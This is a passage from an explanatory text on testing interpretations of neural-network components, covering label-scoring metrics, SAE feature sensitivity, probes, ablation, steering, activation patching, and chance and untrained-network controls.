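The 50% figure depends on how many sentences of each kind the researchers included, so it isn't an estimate of precision in ordinary text. They also counted any activation above zero as firing, and a higher threshold might have removed many false alarms. Some labels were too vague to score with confidence. One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark fits. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the words "related to".

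### Scores that fall when the label is wrong

Even with good test inputs, a researcher can choose a measure that doesn't penalize a bad label. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on the pets. The table gives their figures, with precision and recall in the detector's sense. The last column shows intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either.

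| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that fires on pets, the label "animal" has perfect precision because every pet is an animal. A researcher who asks people whether the label fits the images on which the neuron fires is measuring only precision, and so can't tell that "animal" is too broad. Recall alone can't show that a label is too narrow, since "dog" and "cat" score as high as "pet".

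Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to evaluate 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. They started with neurons and labels known to match well. In the missing labels test, they marked the concept as absent from about half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they marked the concept as present in random inputs until about twice as many had it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good measure's score should fall in each test. To pass, the score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on image and language models and on simulated ideal neurons.

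Only five measures clearly passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity (which compares two lists of numbers by their direction) and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. Accuracy failed both tests. The more common AUC is the chance that a random positive input gets a higher value than a random negative one. It fell for only 59% of neurons when the label became too broad.

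Most of the failures happen because the concepts are rare. Suppose a component fires on exactly the 10,000 animal words in a million, and an overly broad label covers those words and 10,000 others. Compared with a correct label, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. If the concept occurred only 100 times in a million words, a label that covered 100 extra words would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but F1 would still fall to 0.67.

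The results also depend heavily on how the inputs are chosen. With inputs drawn evenly from the whole dataset, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons in the extra labels experiment. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60%. Simulation scoring usually uses correlation with this second kind of sample, so a high simulation score is weak evidence that a label isn't too broad. Using real broader categories instead of random extra labels, such as "animal" for "dog", gave nearly the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, since a measure could pass both tests and still have other faults.

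### Features that miss similar texts

Low recall may come from a label that is too broad, but a component can also fail to activate on texts that closely resemble the ones that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 short excerpts that activated a feature, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and calculated the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. In early trials they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written label, but fewer of its texts then activated the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

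They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Most features did well. Features with high-scoring labels usually had good sensitivity, but a high score didn't guarantee it. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 in a standard automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

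The misses could have occurred because the model wrote poor texts, so people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it. The raters did not know which kind they were judging. They rated 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, close to the 83% for genuine activating texts, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated.

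The figures leave out 79% of the features in SAEs of this size. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 excerpts from 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened. Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether a label has the right scope. A feature that fires on every mention of watermelon would have perfect sensitivity even if its label were "fruit".

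Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline also appeared across seven types of smaller SAE.

One known cause of such misses is feature absorption, which Tian and colleagues attribute to work by Chanin and others. When one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra, the general feature may not activate on inputs where the specific feature does. This happens because SAE training penalizes total activation. Suppose a model represents a sparrow as one unit along an "animal" direction plus one unit along a perpendicular "sparrow" direction. An SAE could use a feature for each direction, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also point the sparrow feature halfway between the two directions. That feature alone would then reconstruct the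 sum equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty would be smaller and the animal feature would stay at zero.

The animal feature would still fire on dogs and horses, and its strongest examples would still suggest "animals". If sparrows made up 2% of animal mentions, missing all of them would lower recall by only two percentage points. A researcher has to measure recall separately for different kinds of animal to find such gaps. The gap may exist only in the SAE, since in this example the model itself represents sparrows as animals.

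### Repeating the measurement

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the component. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled and scored SAE features from the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is close to 1 if the same features score well every time. If it is near 0, a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus.

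| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores changed little when the researchers reworded a label, but drawing new examples from the same collection almost completely changed how the features ranked. For both methods, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

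Scores may differ between collections because a feature can behave differently in computer code and in prose. This explanation is less convincing for two collections of general web text, but their scores also disagreed. The intraclass correlation can also be low if the features differ little in quality, since that leaves few lasting differences to detect. The study used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact values may not hold in other set-ups.

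Averages were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. These scores could therefore describe a large group of features, but a single score from one small draw is poor evidence for a particular label. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting how well the results agree.

Automated similarity measures rated the labels as close even when their scores differed widely, so comparing the labels themselves would not have revealed the problem.

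Yan and colleagues tested whether a neuron's label changes with the images used to choose it. They drew 100 new sets of images from one original set, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and used an automatic method to choose each neuron's best label on each new set. With a method called Network Dissection, a neuron's most frequent label was chosen in 79% of the runs on average in the image classifier ResNet-50, 91% in a second classifier and 28% in a third. Covering 90% of the runs in the third classifier took about seven labels per neuron. They recommend reporting such a set of labels when no single label is chosen reliably. Their guarantee that the set probably includes the right label holds only if that label was among the candidates.

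All 100 sets came from the same source, so the method measures variation from random sampling, not the changes between collections that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Yan and colleagues mention a hypothetical neuron in a chest X-ray model that is labeled "lung opacity" but responds to one hospital's markings on the images. If nearly all the images with lung opacity came from that hospital, that label could score highest in every run, and the researcher would need X-rays from other hospitals to discover the mistake.

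## Changing the component to see whether the network uses it

A component can fire on every animal in a text, and on little else, without affecting what the network writes. Suppose the invented "animal" component is a neuron. If the units that receive its activation all multiply it by weights close to zero, the activation has almost no effect on anything that follows. The weights may be this small because the neuron was useful only earlier in training, or because later layers get the same information from somewhere else. Scores on test inputs can't show whether the network uses the neuron, however many inputs the researcher tries, because they measure only its activation. To find out, the researcher has to change the component and see what happens to the output.

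### What a trained probe shows

Trained probes, which are usually weighted sums of a layer's activations, have the same limitation. If a probe is highly accurate on new sentences and beats a control for chance, the activations contain the information. But the researcher fits the probe's weights, and the network's later layers may combine the activations differently.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information a probe can read from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations BERT uses to predict words. They then removed the classifier's direction from every activation vector and trained a new classifier on what was left, repeating this until the newest classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.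 Finally, they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

Removing a direction d of length 1 from a list of activations x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

In the earlier example, with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the activation along the direction was 2. Subtracting 2 × 0.6 from the first activation and 2 × 0.8 from the second leaves 0.8 and −0.6. The activation along the direction is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

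Removing directions can damage a network no matter what information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
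| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT seems to use parts of speech, since removing information about them lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 4. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the part of speech back as an extra input and retrained the last step. Accuracy recovered fully, so the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 directions from a list of 768 numbers leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much.

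The probe could also detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may still use it, though. The table comes from sentences in which BERT can see the word it is predicting, which is why its accuracy is so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after removing phrase starts and to 56.2% after removing phrase ends. The corresponding random removals lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%, so phrase boundaries may help a little. BERT may also use them in earlier layers, and linear classifiers can't remove information they can't detect.

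### Switching a component off

The simplest intervention on a single component is ablation. The researcher runs the network on an input, runs it again with the component's activation fixed at zero or at its average value, and compares the outputs. If the output gets worse, the network needed the component for that input.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether the most selective units in image classifiers are also the most important. Their measure of a unit's selectivity was

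selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activation on the class that activates it most and r its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from ablating a unit (0.095). In networks that classify small photographs the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, though nearly all of this came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

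But they measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured it for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points (50/365).

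Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduces overall accuracy less than removing other units, but they found that it reduces accuracy more on the worst-affected class. Chance will inflate the largest of 365 per-class drops, but it wouldn't explain why the most damaged classes closely matched what the units responded to. A prediction about ablation therefore has to specify the inputs on which the damage should appear.

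As with the frog's optic tectum, evidence that the network uses a unit doesn't establish what the unit represents, since changing a unit that represents pillows or bedside lamps might cause the same pattern of losses.

### Turning a component up

In steering, the researcher instead raises the component's activation while the model generates text, usually by adding a multiple of the component's direction to the layer's activations, and looks for a change in the text. If a concept appears that was absent before, raising the activation was sufficient to produce it in that context.

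The best-known example is from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained an SAE with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The paper separates the claim that the concept is reliably present when such a feature is active from the claim that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

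For the first claim, the researchers had another model rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and the strong ones all fit the label well. The evidence for the second claim comes from steering. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that turning the feature up makes the model's responses focus on the bridge. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) says the model brought up the bridge in every output, whatever the context. A short summary of the research, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, reports that the model identified itself as the bridge when the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest recorded value.

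These effects are specific to the bridge, since a feature for tourist attractions in general should have made the model talk about the Eiffel Tower as well. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label fits only very high activations. In Anthropic's own ratings, a typical text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Steering at ten times the maximum can't answer this objection, because the disputed activations are weak. To test them, a researcher would have to raise and lower the feature within its ordinary range.

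### Labels that fit the inputs but not the outputs

A label based on what activates a feature may be a poor guide to what the feature does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. Raising a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, though the feature doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age. Raising a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration itself. The measurements were noisy, with ten sampled answers per question, and 29 features are a tiny part of the SAE.

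In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. They found that the same feature rarely scores highly as both. Leaving out features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. A researcher who chooses a feature for steering by looking at the examples that activate it will therefore often choose one that has little effect on the output.

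*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) recommends describing both a feature's inputs and its outputs, and proposes writing labels from the words the feature promotes. Such labels can fail to describe features that no word expresses well, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

A test of outputs can also easily be too weak. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests a label by having a language model use it to distinguish text written with the labelled feature turned up from text written with random features turned up. Random features, like random excerpts, are easy negatives, so any label on roughly the right topic would pass. A harder test would use text written with related features turned up, such as "plants" or "pets".

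A study of medical errors shows most clearly the gap between reading information from a network and controlling its behavior. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used four language models and four sets of medical questions, and trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question wrongly. The probes had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then changed the activations of the neurons most associated with wrong answers and compared the effect with that of changing random neurons.

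| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Change in output, random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Difference | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

The interval for the difference includes zero, and the result was not significant in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Stronger interventions didn't change how often the models were right either. Some of the 16 tests could hardly have reached significance, though. One model gave only 89 wrong answers on one set, which leaves about 18 in the fifth of the data that Vankadaru and colleagues kept for testing. The interval is also just wide enough to include a small real advantage.

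Probes on 500 random neurons did about as well as the best probes, so the information was spread widely. Changing a few neurons may therefore leave many copies of it intact, and Vankadaru and colleagues limit their conclusion to changes of this kind in a single layer.

Another possible explanation is that the neurons track how difficult a question is. The probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Lowering the activations of "difficulty" neurons won't give a model the right drug dose if it never learned it. If the neurons do track difficulty, a better way to test whether the model uses them would be to see if changing them makes it express more or less doubt.

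### Copying an activation between runs

Activation patching gives a component the value it has on a different input, as in the test of the "years" explanation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher copies the component's activation from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information that matters for recalling where a landmark is.

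The researcher can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the layer alone. If the activation along a direction v of length 1 is p in the first run and q in the second, the patched activations are

x_patched = x + (p − q) v

where x is the layer's list of activations in the second run. A successful patch shows that the change was sufficient in that sentence, with everything else in the network left as it was. It doesn't show that the component would produce "Paris" by itself.

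An earlier table gave the predictions of interpretation A (the text refers to an animal) for switching the invented component off and on. The next table adds patching and more outputs that must not change, again assuming that the network uses the component.

| Intervention | What should change | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: hold the component at its average for texts without animals | "beak" becomes less likely after "The sparrow opened its" | "twelve" after "The cuckoo clock struck", and the continuations of sentences about oak trees |
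| Steering: raise it to 6, its usual value on animals | "fur" and "barked" become more likely in a description of an empty room | Grammar, simple arithmetic and the language the model writes in |
| Patching: copy it from a sentence about a crane that is a bird into one about a crane that is a machine | "It flew away" becomes more likely and "It lifted the beam" less likely | Where the scene takes place |

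Patching can also help distinguish between the interpretations. If both cranes stand on the same mudflat, B (an animal word occurs, whatever its sense) and D (pets and the countryside) predict the same activation in both sentences, so copying it from one to the other should change nothing. C (a living thing) makes the same prediction as A for the cranes but not for an oak tree. If C is right, copying the activation from a sentence about an oak into the one about the mechanical crane should make the network treat the crane as alive. If A is right, it should have no effect.

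Copying the component's activation from a sentence about a horse into one about a sparrow should have little effect if the component represents only "animal", because both are animals. If the copy makes the network more likely to predict "hooves", the component carries information about which animal it is, and "animal" is too broad a label.

### From Dallas to Austin

A claim about a circuit predicts what will happen to several components at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

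For "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million features imitate the original model's neurons. They used it to draw a graph of which features affect which others, and grouped the important features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so it is evidence for both two-step reasoning and memorization.

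The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also held for the original model. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, then suppressed each group by pushing its activations below zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's completions were no longer capitals.

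The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This is strong evidence that the features affect the answer, and that the effect depends on the state. It is weaker evidence for the label "California", because features that meant "Sacramento" would have produced the same answer. One could test the label by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for a state's largest city, where only features that meant "California" should produce "Los Angeles".

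In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", that were active at the end of the previous line of a poem. Suppressing these features and activating ones for "green" changed the last word of the next line when they did it at the line break, but not at other tokens, as one would expect if the model chose the rhyme at the line break.

The method guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model because it blocks knock-on effects before a chosen layer. Changes in features up to that layer must match the graph's direct predictions, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. They chose their examples from successes, and write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

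### Activations the network never produces

Steering a feature to ten times its maximum puts the network in a state that no text would produce. Morcos and colleagues similarly point out that if a researcher ablates a unit by fixing it at a value it almost never takes, the network will probably perform badly whatever the unit represents. The choice between two ordinary values also matters. In their photograph classifiers, fixing units at their average hurt performance more than fixing them at zero.

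When Anthropic steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge stayed fairly steady at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Outside that range, it fell sharply for every feature. Anthropic suggests that adding a constant to the activations may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model.

Researchers can reduce the risk that an abnormal state explains the result by keeping the component within the range of values they have recorded and by changing random components by the same amount for comparison. They can also increase the change in small steps. If "fur" and "barked" become more likely as soon as the component reaches its usual value for text about animals, an abnormal state is a poor explanation. The content of the output is also evidence, because general damage could make a model write nonsense but is unlikely to make it write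 consistently about one subject, such as a particular bridge.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching avoids extreme values, since it copies an activation that the network really produced. When a researcher patches only one direction, however, the result can still be a combination that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns the number x into three activations, x, 0 and x, and computes

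output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third activation alone determines the output. The first never affects it, and the second could but is always 0. Patching the third activation from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives activations of 1, 0 and 5 and an output of 5, as expected.

Suppose we now patch along a direction that weights the first two activations equally and ignores the third. The first activation is 4 higher for the input of 5, and the patch splits this difference between the first two, adding 2 to each. The activations become 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works, but it does so through the dormant second activation, which plays no part when the network runs normally.

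Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store, and which breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". It should continue with "Mary". They searched one layer of neurons for a direction that carries the order of the names, and patched it between sentences with opposite orders. The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. But when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the patch reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name.

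They also found a direction that passed this check. It lies in the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 141%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. After they removed the part of the direction with no direct effect, patching still reduced the preference by 128%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check also rejects correct answers. They applied it to the third activation in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Part of that activation's direction lies among the combinations that cancel out in the output. Without this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so under the check, the correct direction would count as an illusion.

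This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the patch give 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so both pass the rescaled check. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this example. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the tiny network, because the directions swap roles when its activations are described along different axes. They rely instead on the cases in real models.

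Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the layer of neurons changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The comparable figure in their own work is often far higher, around 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently shifts the model's preference by about half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons.

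However the dispute is settled, a successful patch along one direction shows that the network can respond to that direction. To claim that the network normally does, a researcher should also patch the whole component and check that the patched activations resemble ones that real inputs produce.

### Components that compensate

An intervention can also leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the component. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others on backup components in language models, which are normally inactive but become active when a researcher ablates another component. In the invented example, a second "animal" component might become active when the first is ablated, so "beak" would stay as likely as before. Later layers could also get the information from another word in the sentence, such as "feathers".

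Ablation can also mislead when a network holds several copies of the same information. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study in which ablating units one at a time suggested that selective units are no more important than others. Ablating many together suggested that selectivity helps slightly. Zhou and colleagues also ablated units in groups, choosing the ones that mattered most for a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups had a negligible effect, so the damage didn't come merely from removing more units.

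Ablation also tests only the finished network. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, since a network trained without them might have found another solution.

If ablating the invented component doesn't change the probability of "beak", the researcher should therefore look for backups before rejecting the claim that the network uses it. They can record which later components become more active, then ablate those together with the first. They should also check that ablating a component already known to matter in such sentences, using the same method, changes the output. If "beak" is still as likely as before, the network probably doesn't use the component to continue sentences about sparrows. The component may still respond only to animals, so A may still be correct.

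## Controls for chance and for untrained networks

Researchers often start with a concept and look for a component that matches it. To find an "animal" component, they might record the activations of 10,000 components on a few animal words and a few other words, then keep the component that best separates the two groups. With so many candidates, some will separate the groups by chance. A component can also separate them for a reason unrelated to what the network learned. Null controls repeat the test in a setting where the claim can't be true, to measure how often components pass for either reason.

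### Forty lucky components

Suppose the researcher uses five animal words and five others, and a component passes if its activation is higher on every animal word than on any other word. If the component has nothing to do with animals, its ten activations are in random order. The number of ways to pick which five words come out on top is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

and only one of these is the set of five animals. The component therefore passes with probability 1/252, and among 10,000 such components about 40 will pass. If the network also contains one real animal component, it will be one of 41 that look equally good.

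With ten words of each kind, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the twenty words, so the expected number of components that pass the test by chance is about 0.05 out of 10,000. Ten words of each kind are therefore enough for 10,000 components, but not for an SAE with a million features, where about five would still pass by chance.

Loosening the test slightly makes a component much more likely to pass by chance. If the researcher allows one other word into the top five, 26 of the 252 orders count as a pass, and about 1,030 of the 10,000 components pass. With ten words of each kind, five or six components pass if one other word is allowed into the top ten.

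The simplest way to correct for the size of a search is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 10,000 components, a component's result must have a probability of 0.000005 or less of occurring by chance. Perfectly separating ten examples that have a property from ten that don't has a chance probability of 0.0000054, which just misses this threshold, but eleven of each is enough. The number of tests has to include every component searched, including those in layers the researcher tried and abandoned.

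Testing on fresh inputs is usually an easier remedy. If the researcher tests the 40 lucky components on five new animal words and five new other words, the expected number that pass again is 40/252, or about 0.16. The final test also needs fresh inputs because the scores that got a component chosen are too high on average. A component that ranked ten words perfectly may rank the next ten much worse.

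These remedies address only chance. If the animal words also differ from the rest in another way, such as length, the researcher still needs contrast pairs.

### The dead salmon

Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem, since one scan can involve over 100,000 measurements. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The signal during the photographs differed from the signal at rest, at the 0.001 significance level, in 16 of 8,064 small volumes (voxels), some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

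About eight voxels should pass at that level by chance, and because neighbouring voxels have similar readings, these false positives tend to cluster and look like active regions. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a relaxed error rate of 25%. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

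In the later journal article, Bennett and colleagues note that the Bonferroni correction can be too strict when measurements are correlated, removing real effects along with false ones. Researchers can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. This may suit a researcher who wants a list of several hundred candidate features and can accept that 5% are wrong, but someone who plans to build an alarm on a single feature needs the stricter standard.

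### Searching for a concept that doesn't exist

A researcher can also measure the luck in a search directly, by repeating the search with random words in place of animals. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, did this for four language models. In the running total of each model's layer outputs, they searched for the single number whose sign best separates a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. The score was

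score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

where p is the share of the concept's words that make the number positive and q is the share of other words that do. An unrelated number scores about 0.5. For about 175 concepts, including animals, with 50 words each, the best number scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average, depending on the model.

They then searched with 100 sets of 50 random tokens. The best number for such a set often scored well above 0.5, and the top 5% of sets reached 0.63 to 0.65. The results for real concepts should be compared with about 0.65, and they are still well above it. This control makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a number labeled "animal" responds to nouns in general, because animal words are nearly all nouns for physical things and random tokens have nothing in common. Random sets of concrete nouns would be a better control for the label "animal".

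A trained probe can score well by memorizing, as well as by chance. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "sparrow" might always count as a verb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

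| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the small network could memorize nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations are organized by part of speech.

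*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the probe may not be the cause of a high score on the control task. One probe still scored 74% on random parts of speech, although the paper's other experiments had suggested that it was unusually selective. Control tasks assume that the activations contain no information about the random tags, but activations that identify a word contain everything needed to look up its tag. A small difference between the real and control scores may therefore only mean that words are easy to identify.

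Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. More careful versions let the control probe use whatever shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run will work. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in AUC in one model and 0.263 in another, and position can't explain this difference. For the "animal" component, a researcher could similarly shuffle the labels only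 among words that are equally common.

### Labelling the features of an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the usual SAE pipeline on language models that had learned little or nothing. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomized versions of each. One version had random weights throughout. Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomized everything else. They also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embeddings, so that the same token had a different input each time it appeared. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

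In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while noise inputs scored close to chance. The trained and randomized scores differed in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, at least in larger models.

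The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is one token's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires only on "sparrow" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight animal names has an entropy of 3. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized versions it was usually lower, and it didn't rise in the same way, because many features fired on only one or a few tokens. Entropy isn't enough by itself, since features for the noise inputs also had high entropy. It suggests an abstract concept only when the feature's label also scores well.

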